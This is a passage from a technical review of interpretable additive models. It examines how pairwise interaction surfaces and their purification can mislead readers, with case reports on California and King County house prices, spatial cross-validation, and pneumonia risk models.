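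Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement. Their explanation is that some doctors kept most plots and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others accepted only what matched their knowledge. This difference can't easily account for the result, because alpha would still have been about 0.28 if six doctors had kept every plot and the other six had rejected only the four contradictory ones. Probably either very few doctors rejected the contradictory plots, or the doctors rejected the other four about as often.

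The doctors may still have seen the problems. In several comments, they complained that parts of a plot contradicted medical knowledge, and a doctor might notice an error but keep the plot anyway. The analysis reports how well the doctors agreed with one another, not how often they rejected each kind of plot. The standard for judging the plots was also uncertain, because the team that selected them found it hard to decide which heatmaps contradicted medical knowledge.

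The doctors also could not tell whether a strange patch in a plot was based on a few patients or hundreds, because the study had left out the histograms of the data and the confidence intervals to keep the plots simple. One doctor complained about this. In the FINCH study, experts could compare the model's curve with the actual outcomes and see its uncertainty, and three of the five used these features to check their results.

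A better test would be to plant a known error in a surface, such as an expensive area in the middle of a desert, and measure how many readers find it with and without the data counts shown.

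## Case report: latitude and longitude in California house prices

A model of California house prices produced this kind of error without anyone planting it. Its surface for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Lengerich and colleagues published the surface in 2020 and showed that purification removed the peak. Such a peak is obviously wrong, and an example with four numbers is enough to show how it can arise.

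### The data

Kelley Pace and Ronald Barry published this dataset in 1997, using the 1990 US census. Each of the 20,640 rows covers one block group, or district. According to *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees* (2023), this is the smallest area for which the Census Bureau publishes sample data, typically with 600 to 3,000 people. The outcome is the district's median house value. The eight features are latitude, longitude, median income, median housing age, population, and the numbers of households, rooms and bedrooms. A common version of the data replaces some totals with averages per household. No column gives distance to the sea or school quality, so a model can account for these mainly through the coordinates.

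*Regionally Additive Models* (Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues, 2023) reports recorded values from about 15,000 to 500,000 dollars. Values above half a million are entered as 500,001. This applies to 965 districts, almost 5% of the total, and no plot based on these data can show price differences among them. The cap probably affects other curves too. In a pairwise model from *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues, 2021), price rises almost in a straight line with median income up to about 100,000 dollars, then stays flat. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that income has no effect on price above that level, but it seems likelier that many of the richest districts have already reached the cap.

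The data suit a test of readability because most readers know roughly where the coast, San Francisco and Los Angeles are, and expect houses there to cost more than houses in the desert. California is also hard to show on a heatmap because its coast runs diagonally from north-west to south-east and the state fills less than half of the latitude-longitude rectangle around it. An unmasked heatmap colours the whole rectangle, including the ocean in the south-west and Nevada in the north-east.

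### The peak in the Pacific

The model with the ocean peak was a depth-two XGBoost model, not an EBM. Lengerich and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to the COMPAS data. They showed the raw surface, the purified surface and a map of California side by side. Only the raw surface was highest over the sea. They attribute this peak to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco metropolitan areas.

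An invented example shows how two cities on land can create a peak in predicted prices at sea. San Francisco is north-west of Los Angeles, so the two cities are opposite corners of a rectangle on the map. The inland corner, at San Francisco's latitude and Los Angeles's longitude, is near the Nevada border. The ocean corner, at Los Angeles's latitude and San Francisco's longitude, is in the Pacific, more than 150 kilometres from land. In the example, houses cost 400,000 dollars in both cities and 100,000 at the inland corner, and the ocean corner has no data.

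An additive model has one contribution for north or south and one for west or east. Going west from the inland corner to San Francisco adds 300,000 dollars, and going south from the inland corner to Los Angeles also adds 300,000. The ocean corner is both west and south of the inland corner, so the model adds both amounts. In thousands of dollars:

ocean = San Francisco + Los Angeles − inland = 400 + 400 − 100 = 700

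The model fits all three places with data exactly, so no measure of accuracy reveals the problem. The lower the price in the inland corner, the higher the price the model predicts for the ocean. The predicted 700 is also well above the cap, so no district in the data could have that price.

If the model predicts the logarithm of the price, as several models of these data do, the contributions multiply. Each step from the inland corner then multiplies the price by four, so the price at the ocean corner is 1,600.

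Boosted trees can behave similarly because the model adds their predictions together. One tree may raise predictions west of some longitude, and another may raise them south of some latitude. Both increases apply in the ocean, where there is no data to correct them. Smooth surfaces have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If prices rise towards a well-kept park, a spline may keep rising inside the park, where there are no houses. The four-corner example shows how an ocean peak can arise, but the real XGBoost model was more flexible, so the example does not show exactly how its peak arose.

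### The prediction for the ocean

Suppose the model has a constant of 400 and stores everything else it has learned about location in the interaction surface. The next table shows the result of purifying that surface with equal weights.

| Corner | Surface before | Surface after | Sum of main effects after | Prediction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Los Angeles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
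| Inland | −300 | 0 | −300 | 100 |
| Ocean | +300 | 0 | +300 | 700 |

Before purification, the surface has its highest value in the ocean. Afterwards it is blank, because the function is additive. The two main effects now each add 150 in the ocean, and the model still predicts 700 there. Lengerich and colleagues write that after purification "this problem goes away", which is true of the surface. But purification did not change their model's prediction for any point in the Pacific. They did not report such a prediction, though anyone with the model could compute it.

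The same arithmetic can cause errors in mountains and deserts with few districts. Somebody might use a predicted house price there, whereas nobody needs one for the open sea.

The ocean prediction also affects how the cities look on a purified plot. Suppose a more flexible model fits the three land corners exactly and predicts v for the ocean. The double difference is then v − 700. As in the earlier example of patients who never have both risk factors, uniform weights spread this difference over all four corners, while empirical weights put all of it in the empty ocean corner.

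| Ocean prediction v | Uniform weights: both cities | Uniform weights: inland and ocean | Empirical weights: land | Empirical weights: ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | +75 | −75 | 0 | −300 |
| 100 | +150 | −150 | 0 | −600 |

All three models make the same predictions on land and differ only in what they predict for the Pacific. With uniform weights, one model's plot shows nothing at San Francisco and Los Angeles, while another's shows two bright spots there. Masking the ocean does not help, because the ocean value has already changed the colours on land. With empirical weights, purification can put a deep hollow in the sea where the raw surface had a peak. Lengerich and colleagues do not state which weights they used in their description of the Californian plot.

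The joint effect avoids this difficulty because the differences between its values at the three land corners are the same in every row of the table, and a mask can hide the ocean.

### Other models of the same data

Giles Hooker used the Californian data in 2007 when he developed the weighted functional ANOVA, the form of the decomposition that purification computes. His method used a grid and a set of basis functions, while purification takes its cells from the trees. Lengerich and colleagues say that his result for latitude and longitude was similar to theirs, and that taking cells from the trees gives a finer estimate of where the data lie. The similarity suggests that the two ways of computing the decomposition agree, but it is weaker evidence about house prices, because both analyses used the same data and imposed the same kind of conditions, and Hooker also co-wrote the 2020 paper.

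A model with only main effects adds one effect for latitude and another for longitude, regardless of how they combine. In Park and colleagues' neural model without pairs, latitude contributed most to the prediction for one district, and they interpret this as a low price because "the latitude is not good". But very different places can have nearly the same latitude. Santa Monica's passes within 15 kilometres of Twentynine Palms, in the desert. When Park and colleagues added pairs, the surface for latitude and longitude became important and the two main effects lost importance.

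Konstantinov and Utkin (2021), in *Attention-like feature explanation for tabular data*, used curves to explain a boosted-tree model of the same data. They found four important features: income, longitude, rooms per household and people per household. They add that the paper introducing neural additive models singled out only income and longitude. Concurvity may explain why latitude is missing, because the coast runs diagonally and latitude and longitude have a correlation of about −0.92 across the districts. Its absence therefore does not show that latitude has little effect on house prices. Their explanation also covered the full range of every feature, and the resulting rectangle of latitudes and longitudes includes the ocean and part of Nevada.

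**Regional curves.** Gkolemis and colleagues keep single-feature curves but let them differ between regions, much as CALM does. They use a neural network as the reference model and an EBM to fit the curves. The longitude curve split at a latitude of 34.9 degrees, which separates the Los Angeles area from the Central Valley and the Bay Area. Prices south of the split fall almost in a straight line towards the east, while those north of it fall much faster at first. The latitude curve split at a longitude of −120.31 degrees.

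One longitude curve is not enough for the whole state. Santa Barbara and Fresno, for example, have nearly the same longitude, but Santa Barbara is on the coast and Fresno is far inland. The split also prevents the simplest version of the ocean peak, because the premium for San Francisco's longitude no longer applies south of the line. But it creates an artificial border, where neighbouring districts can fall under different curves. The splits lowered the typical error only moderately, from about 90,000 to 82,500 dollars. Gkolemis and colleagues also acknowledge that the fitted longitude curves did not exactly match the neural network's regional effects.

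**Products of curves.** Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, multiply curves instead of adding them. Each stage of their model is a difference between two products:

stage(x) = λ₊ m₊₁(x₁) m₊₂(x₂) … − λ₋ m₋₁(x₁) m₋₂(x₂) …

Every curve m is positive and depends on one feature. Each later stage fits what the earlier stages leave unexplained. The model examined for California has two stages.

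The first stage is active along the coast. Its longitude curves peak near −118.5 and −122.5 degrees, the longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco, and its latitude curves peak near 37.5, the latitude of the Bay Area. Their product is correctly high around San Francisco, but it is also high where the Bay Area's latitude crosses Los Angeles's longitude, in a sparsely populated region far inland near the Nevada border. The first stage therefore predicts prices that are too high there, and the second stage subtracts the excess.

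This false peak appeared at the inland corner of the four-corner example, not in the ocean. A plausible reason is that the inland region has few districts, so a large first-stage error there adds little to the total. Those few districts still left residuals for the second stage to correct. The ocean has no residuals, so nothing in the data would lead later stages to correct an error there.

Liu and Hiabu also explain why the shape of the data leaves such models undetermined. In the four-corner example, if the factors for north, south, east and west are all 20, every corner is 20 × 20 = 400. Doubling the factor for north and halving the factor for west leaves San Francisco at 40 × 10 = 400 and Los Angeles at 400, but raises the inland corner to 800 and lowers the ocean corner to 200. If the data came only from the two cities, both versions would fit equally well.

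The paper cites the spikes near big cities in its model's latitude and longitude plots as a strength, since the plots for an EBM and XGBoost mostly rise or fall steadily. But the spike at the Bay Area's latitude is also one of the two that cross inland and cause the false peak. A spike that matches a known city can still be wrong for every other place on the same latitude, though readers will probably find it reassuring.

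Some models fit latitude and longitude as one joint surface, without a separate term for each. *Structural Neural Additive Models* (2023) uses a spline surface for the pair, on the grounds that they are more meaningful together, and curves for the other features. *Efficient Estimation of Partially Linear Models for Spatial Data over Complex Domain* (2016) adds a surface g(latitude, longitude) to a regression for the logarithm of the price. It builds the surface from triangles that cover the state instead of a rectangle, so the surface does not extend over the ocean. For comparison, the paper also fitted an ordinary regression without location. One coefficient was "obviously against the common sense" of the housing market, and the paper suggests that the missing location may be the reason.

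Such models cannot show how much of the location effect is an interaction, but a reader who wants to know where houses are expensive doesn't need that information. Even a correct surface for location is incomplete if other effects vary from place to place. *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees* lets the effects of income, housing age and household numbers change with latitude and longitude. *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization* (2019) looks for similar differences in data from a 2011 survey by summarizing a flexible model separately for different areas. An income effect that depends on both coordinates can be a three-way interaction, which a pairwise model cannot represent.

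### Why the interaction depends on the axes

A pure interaction is defined relative to the features, and here the features are the north-south and east-west axes of a map. The Californian coast follows neither. Let x be longitude and y latitude, both standardized, and treat the coast as a straight line from north-west to south-east. The distance inland is then

u = (x + y)/√2

and v = (y − x)/√2 gives the position along the coast. Suppose that prices depend only on u. If they fall in a straight line as u grows, the effect is a straight line in x plus a straight line in y, and there is no interaction. But prices more plausibly fall steeply near the sea and then level off, and such a curve does produce an interaction. The simplest curved term shows why:

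u² = ½x² + ½y² + xy

With u and v as the features, this is one main effect and the interaction surface is blank. With latitude and longitude, it contains the product xy. If the coordinates are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of the variance of u² that belongs to the pure interaction is

(1 − ρ)² / (2(1 + ρ²))

This share is 50% when the coordinates are uncorrelated and 99.8% at California's correlation of −0.92. It would be lower for real prices, because they also have a straight-line component and the districts are not normally distributed. Still, the same price pattern can be entirely a main effect in one set of axes and almost entirely an interaction in the other.

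Rotating the axes therefore moves part of the predicted price between the curves and the surface, but for a given function the joint effect does not change, because the predicted price at each place stays the same. Ba's *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms* studies the general case of functions that need many terms in their original coordinates but few after a suitable change of axes.

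Refitting a model in rotated axes can also change its predictions. In the four-corner example, a curve for the distance inland would be 400 at the coast and 100 near Nevada. A tree model would extend the coastal value out to sea, predicting 400 for the ocean instead of 700, so the false peak depends on the axes. Trees that split parallel to latitude and longitude also can only approximate a diagonal coast with a staircase.

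The latitude and longitude axes are a map-making convention and could reasonably be rotated, unlike axes such as age and blood pressure, which have a meaning of their own. We can therefore learn little about the housing market from the size of the latitude-longitude interaction, and its importance ranking among other pairs partly reflects the direction in which the coast runs.

### What agreement with the map proves

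The map worked well for finding an error, because a reader can reject a peak in the open sea without knowing any prices. Agreement with the map is weaker evidence, partly because the training data contain the prices in San Francisco and Los Angeles. High values there show that the model has reproduced its data and that the plot displays this. The additive model in the four-corner example would pass the same check, since it is exactly right at all three places a reader could name.

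Readers who know where to look can also find the cities in very different plots, such as a joint effect, two spikes on separate curves, or a checkerboard whose brightness depends on the ocean. *Covariate-dependent Nonparametric $g$-modeling for regression via infinite Mixture-of-Expertizing class* (2026) maps predictions for 3,935 test districts, marks six major cities, and reports that the predictions reproduce the spatial pattern of the observed prices. The model predicts prices well in districts below about 300,000 dollars but tends to predict too low in more expensive ones. Its map looks right even though its prices are too low in many of the places that readers would use to check it. The paper's uncertainty map is more informative because it shows large uncertainty in the expensive coastal cities.

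Cui and colleagues use a looser check. They judge the interaction between latitude and longitude meaningful because the two together specify a location, which "obviously affects the price". Location does affect prices, but it can do so through two main effects with no interaction, so the argument supports including the coordinates more than it supports the interaction.

Disagreement with the map is hard to interpret too, because a location effect is only what location adds to the price once the model has accounted for income, housing age and the other features. Suppose houses cost $400,000 in two districts, and high incomes account for $150,000 of this in one and none of it in the other. The location effects then differ by $150,000 although the prices are equal. A famous rich suburb may therefore look unremarkable on a correct surface. Readers may also have today's prices in mind, while the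 data are from 1990.

Even a correct map of the location effect does not show what causes it, because the coordinates stand in for unmeasured causes, such as distance to the sea in the earlier example. Liu, Mavrin and colleagues call the location part of such models a "latent land desirability surface" in *House Price Modeling over Heterogeneous Regions with Hierarchical Spatial Functional Analysis*. If a large employer leaves a town, the coordinates stay the same and the surface becomes wrong.

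Knowledge about location is also harder to build into a model than knowledge about other features. Watanabe and colleagues required price to move in only one direction with each of income, housing age and number of rooms, which slightly lowered the error on new data. They did not constrain latitude or longitude. Prices do not rise steadily towards the north or the west, so no simple rule of this kind exists for coordinates, and people check the location surface by eye.

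An analyst could make that check stricter by writing down the expected comparisons before seeing the plot. To test the interaction itself, each comparison needs four places at the corners of a latitude-longitude rectangle, all with enough districts. The analyst can then calculate the double difference, which is the east-west difference at one latitude minus the east-west difference at the other, from both the model and held-out prices, and compare the two after adjusting both for the other features.

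## Case reports: location effects outside California

Cheon and colleagues used MJBoost, their boosting method for interactions of any order, to model the prices of 21,613 houses sold in King County, around Seattle, in 2014 and 2015. Three of the 21 features encode place: latitude, longitude and zip code, which has 70 values. They plotted the model's location effect as a single map. The map looks plausible, so it is a useful case for considering what stricter checks would involve.

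### One location value per house

Main effects and pair surfaces account for 99.4% of the variance in the model's predictions, so a reader can inspect nearly all of the model in plots. But no single term shows where houses are expensive, because six terms depend only on location: the main effects of zip code, latitude and longitude, and a surface for each pair of these features. Zip code largely determines latitude and longitude, so a model can divide the same location premium among these terms in many ways.

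Suppose houses in a northern town are worth $200,000 more than houses in a southern one because of their location. The table shows three ways to store this difference, in thousands of dollars.

| Version | Difference from latitude | Difference from zip code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +200 | 0 | +200 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 | +200 |
| 3 | −100 | +300 | +200 |

This is an example of concurvity, so purification doesn't remove the ambiguity, but the sum is the same in every version.

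Cheon and colleagues add up all the main and pair terms of the three place features to get one location effect for each house. This effect ranges from −248,000 dollars at the 1st percentile to +522,000 dollars at the 99th. For black-box models, *GeoShapley* (2023) similarly treats the coordinates as one joint feature when it divides a prediction into shares.

The scatterplot has one coloured point per test house and circles for the towns. The effect is highest in Seattle and, across Lake Washington, in Medina, Mercer Island and Bellevue. It is lowest in the south of the county, around Kent and Federal Way. Grey marks the median effect, which need not be zero, and the colour scale stops at the 99th percentile of the absolute difference from that median. The lake is blank because it has no test houses, so the plot can't show false peaks over water, like the one in the Pacific Ocean, even if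 the model has them.

As with the Californian data, the location effect differs from a map of prices because other features account for part of each price. For example, raising the building grade, a rating of construction quality, from 7 (the most common) to 11 adds 360,000 dollars to the predicted price in this model.

Cheon and colleagues describe the pattern on the map but don't test it. The model's typical error is 100,200 dollars, compared with 105,300 for an EBM, but the test houses are scattered among the training houses.

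### Does size matter more in the north?

Using a single value for each location also assumes that location adds the same amount to every house there. The strongest interaction involving size, between above-ground living area and latitude, gives an idea of how wrong that is. Enlarging a house from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds 300,000 dollars (120 per square foot) at 47.70° north, the latitude of northern Seattle, but 268,000 dollars (107 per square foot) at 47.35°, near Kent and Federal Way.

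The gap between north and south is therefore 32,000 dollars wider for the large house than for the small one. This difference is small compared with the location effect, which spans 770,000 dollars, so one value per house is a reasonable summary if only this interaction term is considered. Cheon and colleagues give no interval for the 32,000 dollars.

The term also depends on modeling price in dollars. If the small house costs 600,000 dollars in the north and 300,000 in the south, the enlargement raises the price by 50% in the north and 89% in the south, so a model of the logarithm of price would show size mattering more in the south. Latitude is again only part of a house's location. For houses of the same size, the term adds the same amount in Seattle as in a rural area due east of it, so a full comparison of two places would also need the surfaces that pair size with longitude and with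 zip code.

### Predictions fixed before the plot

*Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) compares a model of crime in the English city of Hull with expectations that a domain expert set in advance. The XGBoost model predicts the next month's number of crimes in each of 168 small census areas from 30 features and the area's coordinates. The expert named the ten features they expected to matter most and marked the parts of the city they expected to be most informative about crime. The marked parts covered or touched 58 of the 168 areas.

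Geo-SMILE explains a black-box model by changing its inputs in two ways. To rank features, it replaces some of them with their median values, leaves the coordinates alone and records how the average prediction changes. To rank places, it moves five to ten areas at a time to the coordinates of other areas, chosen at random, but keeps each area's own crime history and population. A linear model fitted to 4,000 such combinations then estimates how much each area's position contributes to the average prediction. Mohammadi and Aslansefat rank areas by the absolute size of this contribution.

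| | Ranked highest | Also chosen by the expert | Expected by chance | AUC over the full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 of 30 | 7 | 3.3 | 0.85 |
| Areas | 20 of 168 | 16 | 6.9 | 0.60 |

An AUC of 0.60 means that an area the expert marked ranks above an unmarked one only 60% of the time. Combined with the 16 matches, this implies that nearly all the agreement is at the top of the ranking. Among the other 148 areas, the AUC works out at about 0.47 or 0.48, which is no better than guessing. Neighbouring areas also tend to resemble one another, so the 16 matches amount to fewer than 16 independent successes. Mohammadi and Aslansefat note that their significance test ignores this.

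The Hull model's ranking of places describes a part of the model that adds nothing measurable to its accuracy. The model explains 89.5% of the variance in later months with the coordinates and 89.6% without them, presumably because each area's past crime figures already identify it. It would help to compare the expert's map with a plain list of the areas with the most past crime, since an expert is likely to mark well-known trouble spots.

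Disagreement with one expert is also hard to interpret. The expert may be wrong, the model may have learned the wrong pattern, or the explanation may misrepresent the model. Additive models largely avoid the last problem because their location terms can be summed exactly.

Testing the location effect on house prices would require predictions that a plain map of sale prices gets wrong. Ranking Medina above Kent is too easy a test, because anyone would expect it. A harder test compares two northern neighbourhoods with the same average price, where the houses in one are 1,000 square feet smaller but otherwise similar. At 120 dollars per square foot, the location effect should be about 120,000 dollars higher in the neighbourhood with the smaller houses. If the two effects came out equal, the model would have failed to separate the value of the location from the price of its houses.

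### Outside data

Mohammadi and Aslansefat state that real datasets generally lack a ground truth for how much location contributes. House sale records, for example, don't list a separate price for the address. They therefore rely mainly on other measures, such as how closely the linear model reproduces the black box and how much the rankings change when the study area changes slightly. In a second case, using Seattle house sales, they held back 166 sales at one edge of the region, retrained the model, and added the sales back as a new group. They repeated this at all four edges, and between 85% and 95% of the 20 most influential groups stayed the same. This doesn't show that the map is accurate, because a map with the same errors every time would also pass the test.

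Sale prices of vacant lots would come closer to a ground truth for the effect of location on house prices, because they don't include a building. An analyst could compare the price of a lot, adjusted for its size, with the location effect of the nearest houses. If the two disagreed mainly where houses are grand, the location effect probably includes some of the effect of building quality. But vacant lots are rare in dense neighbourhoods and may be vacant for a reason, such as a steep slope.

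Tax assessors' land values are easier to find but less independent, because assessors often derive them from the same house sales. Sales from later years would show whether the location effect lasts, but not whether it partly reflects building quality, which also lasts. Neither Cheon and colleagues nor Mohammadi and Aslansefat compared a learned location effect with outside measurements of this kind.

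### A surface that stands in for missing causes

Analysts sometimes add a location surface because they lack data on the real causes. In *A case study of hybrid statistical models for analyzing spatio-temporal effects*, Fangueng, Thiemann and colleagues (2026) modelled where people live in Donau-Ries, a rural county in Bavaria. They divided land-cover maps from 2004, 2009, 2015 and 2023 into 25-metre cells and predicted which cells were settlement. Their additive model has separate curves for the distances to farmland, forest and rivers, plus a smooth surface over the coordinates to account for unobserved factors such as population density and local infrastructure.

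The fitted surface had about 29 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of its flexibility, in every year. That is the default maximum for a surface of this kind in mgcv, the spline package that Fangueng and colleagues used. With a higher limit, the surface would probably have followed the settlements even more closely. Fangueng and colleagues conclude that the distances leave a strong spatial pattern unexplained. They list possible causes that the maps don't record, including jobs, land prices, zoning and transport, but the surface can't show how much each contributes.

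The division between the coordinate surface and the curves is unclear because, on a fixed map, the distance to the nearest river also depends only on where a cell lies. If we summed every term that depends only on place, as for King County, the location effect would be the entire model. A more flexible coordinate surface can capture more of the effect of river distance.

Fangueng and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one that has a straight-line effect for the logarithm of each distance and no location surface. They tested both by dividing the county into four sections and predicting each from the other three. In the table, precision is the share of predicted settlement cells that are settlement, recall is the share of actual settlement cells that the model predicts correctly, and F1 combines the two.

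| Model | Fit to its own data (adjusted R²) | Precision, held out | Recall, held out | F1, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, no location surface | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Curves and location surface | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

The additive model fits the data it was fitted to far better than the simpler model does, but it does worse on every measure in sections left out of the fitting. The two models differ in their curves as well as the surface, so the additive model would have to be refitted without the surface to show how much of the loss comes from it. Neither model predicts well. The simpler model's accuracy is 0.76 and the additive model's is 0.70. The simpler model's figures imply that roughly 15% of cells are settlement, so a model that predicted no settlement anywhere would be right about 85% of the time.

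Measuring a suspected cause and adding it to the model tests more directly whether location stands in for it. If the location surface mainly reflects access to roads, it should flatten once the model includes distance to a road.

### Holding out whole regions

The Donau-Ries result is an example of spatial cross-validation, which tests a model on regions left out of its training data. Ahmed and Hawkins (2026), in *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods*, measured how much this matters for house prices, using about 32,000 sales in Toronto and 19,417 sale records from Rawalpindi and Islamabad in Pakistan. Their XGBoost models did not use coordinates, but the Toronto features included the distances to seven city centres and two airports. Distances to three points that don't lie on one line are enough to fix a position, so the model could still learn a location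 effect.

They split each dataset into five parts, once at random and once into compact regions, and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. The table shows their errors in the logarithm of price, converted to percentages.

| | Toronto, random parts | Toronto, regions | Rawalpindi–Islamabad, random parts | Rawalpindi–Islamabad, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.93–0.94 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.11–0.68 |
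| Typical error | 15–16% | 31–38% | 27–28% | 55–136% |

The typical error in Toronto roughly doubles when the model predicts for a region left out of its training data. The worst result, in Rawalpindi–Islamabad, comes from a region where prices differ from those in the rest of the data.

Some of the models' explanations also changed. In Toronto, distance from the main airport had a strong effect in the model trained on a random four fifths of the data and a much weaker one in the model trained on four of the five regions. Closeness to the city centre raised predicted prices in both. An effect that remains when a region is left out deserves more trust, because it can't depend on that region alone. But Ahmed and Hawkins compared only one pair of models in detail for each area, and the models in each pair differed in settings as well as training data.

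Researchers disagree about which kind of split is right. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, compared several in a simulation of forest biomass in the Amazon basin, where they knew the true value everywhere. Random splits worked well when the training points were spread evenly over the map but understated the error when the points were clustered. Holding out blocks usually overstated the error, because the model had to predict much farther from its data than it would when making the finished map. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend choosing splits in which the distances between test and training points match those between the prediction locations and the training points. Even these splits understated the error when the model had to predict an entirely new region.

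They add that models built for explanation probably need tests that force extrapolation. But leaving out Medina removes the only data a location surface could use to estimate prices there, so a bad prediction shows only that the surface records local prices and contains no general rule about what makes a place expensive. The original surface may still be right about Medina. Held-out regions are more informative about the other terms. If the effect of living area changes sharply when the south of King County is missing, it was partly a location effect.

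Varying the size of the held-out blocks shows how far beyond its training data a model can predict. *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (2020) predicts housing prices and other outcomes from satellite images. It divides the United States into a checkerboard, trains the model on the black squares and tests it on the white ones. With squares four degrees wide, performance on housing prices was 35% lower, and it largely stabilized as the squares grew further. The model's predictions were better than plain interpolation between observed values on five of seven outcomes.

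Interpolation is a useful baseline for any location effect because it uses only location. *Evaluation Challenges for Geospatial ML* (2023) recommends this kind of comparison and mapping the prediction errors. If the errors in King County clustered in a few neighbourhoods, the location terms would be too smooth there or the model would lack a feature that matters locally.

### Simulated location effects

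Only simulated data give the true location effect at every point. *M-SGWR* (Lessani, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such data to test geographically weighted regression, which fits a separate regression around each location and gives nearby observations more weight. Both the constant, which acts as the location effect, and the coefficients of the other features vary from place to place.

With 900 locations and smooth true surfaces, the estimated and true surfaces had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In a second simulation, three of the coefficients changed abruptly from place to place, and the standard method smoothed them too much. A new version, which also gives weight to observations with similar feature values, raised the correlations for these three by 5 to 12 percentage points. Lessani and colleagues designed the abrupt surfaces to suit their new version, so the size of its advantage matters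 less than the finding that the standard method can oversmooth abrupt changes.

The location effect was smooth in the second simulation, and both methods' estimates correlated with it about equally well. But the standard method's typical error was 1.18, compared with 0.78 for the new version. Correlation ignores errors in a surface's overall level or scale, so a map can have its peaks in the right places but at the wrong heights. A plausible cause of the standard method's larger error is that variation missing from the over-smoothed coefficients ended up in the location effect.

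*Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?* (2026) tests whether GeoShapley can recover known location effects from trained models, using correlation as its main score. It also smooths the recovered coefficients before scoring them. Both choices suit a study of spatial patterns, but they would hide errors that matter to someone reading dollar values off a map.

An analyst could run a stricter version on the King County data by keeping the real houses and replacing only their prices. The new prices would combine an invented location effect with known effects of size and grade, plus noise. After refitting the model, the analyst would compare the summed location effect with the invented one in dollars, house by house. This would show whether summing recovers the invented effect when latitude, longitude and zip code overlap, and how much of that effect the model wrongly attributes to building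 grade. As a control, the analyst could set the invented location effect to zero, so that any pattern left on the map would be false.

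## Case reports: medicine, engineering and historical records

Anyone who knows a region can check a map of its house prices. Experts checking a medical or engineering model usually have less to go on, and often know only whether a factor should raise or lower the outcome. For example, they expect a high fever to make an infection more dangerous, or stronger shaking to move more ground. When a plot contradicts an expectation like this, either the model or the expectation may be wrong. The data may also contain a true pattern that would do harm if anyone acted on it.

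### Pneumonia: the surface for age and cancer

The best-known case is of that last kind. In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, and one of them predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked. If hospitals had used this rule to decide admissions, they could have sent those patients home. The researchers feared that the neural networks had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression instead.

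In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted a pairwise model to data on 14,199 patients from that project. They found the asthma effect again, as a main effect, and proposed setting it to zero or redrawing it by hand. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause.

The model also had ten surfaces, which raised its AUC only from 0.854 to 0.858. The paper shows five of them and interprets one, the surface for age and cancer. Caruana and colleagues write that among patients with cancer, risk is highest for the youngest and declines with age, while among patients without cancer it rises with age, as expected. They suggest that the youngest cancer patients had childhood cancers that doctors had not managed to cure. This is their own interpretation, and they don't report how doctors read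 any of the surfaces. The best evidence on that question still comes from the twelve doctors in Münster.

They read the interaction surface as if it showed the risk itself. The expected rise with age is in the main effect of age, which goes from −0.25 below age 50 to about +0.35 from age 85. On a pure surface, the values with and without cancer must average zero at every age, so if the values for patients with cancer fall with age, the values for patients without it must rise. That rise would appear even if age had no effect on patients without cancer, so it does not confirm what doctors know about age.

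The joint effect could look quite different. The heatmap's colour scale runs from −0.2 to +0.5. Suppose the youngest cancer patients are at the top of the scale and the oldest at the bottom. Adding the main effect of age gives −0.25 + 0.5 = +0.25 for the youngest and +0.35 − 0.2 = +0.15 for the oldest. The main effect of cancer is the same for both, so the two groups would have nearly the same predicted risk.

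Most of the patients were between 60 and 90, so the most strongly coloured part of the heatmap is probably based on few people. The published heatmaps have no error bars or data counts, although Caruana and colleagues planned to show data density in a deployed version. The data record cancer only as yes or no, and testing the childhood-cancer explanation would require the date of each diagnosis. Caruana nevertheless used the same surface to introduce interactions in two later talks, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017) and *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022).

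Three of the other four surfaces involve blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure of kidney function. Most patients have a value of zero, which means that nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. One edge of each surface therefore describes untested patients, and a doctor who read along the axis from 0 to 20 would be comparing them with tested patients rather than low values with higher ones. Caruana and colleagues discovered the same coding for heart rate when they saw a strange curve. The records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120 because staff had entered all of them as zero.

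### Readmission: 500 surfaces and none on display

The same paper describes a second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of going home. It was trained on 195,901 patients and 3,956 features, and it has 4,456 terms, which implies 500 pairwise surfaces. Adding these surfaces raised the AUC from 0.780 to 0.783. At one minute per surface, a doctor would need more than eight hours to look at them all.

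Caruana and colleagues instead show the six terms that add most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. All 18 terms are curves for single features, so the case does not show whether anyone can read the pairwise surfaces. For one patient, all six terms are for drugs that accompany cancer treatment, and together they add 1.54 to the log-odds. The paper describes this as a tripling of the odds, but adding 1.54 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 4.7.

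### Sideways ground movement in Christchurch

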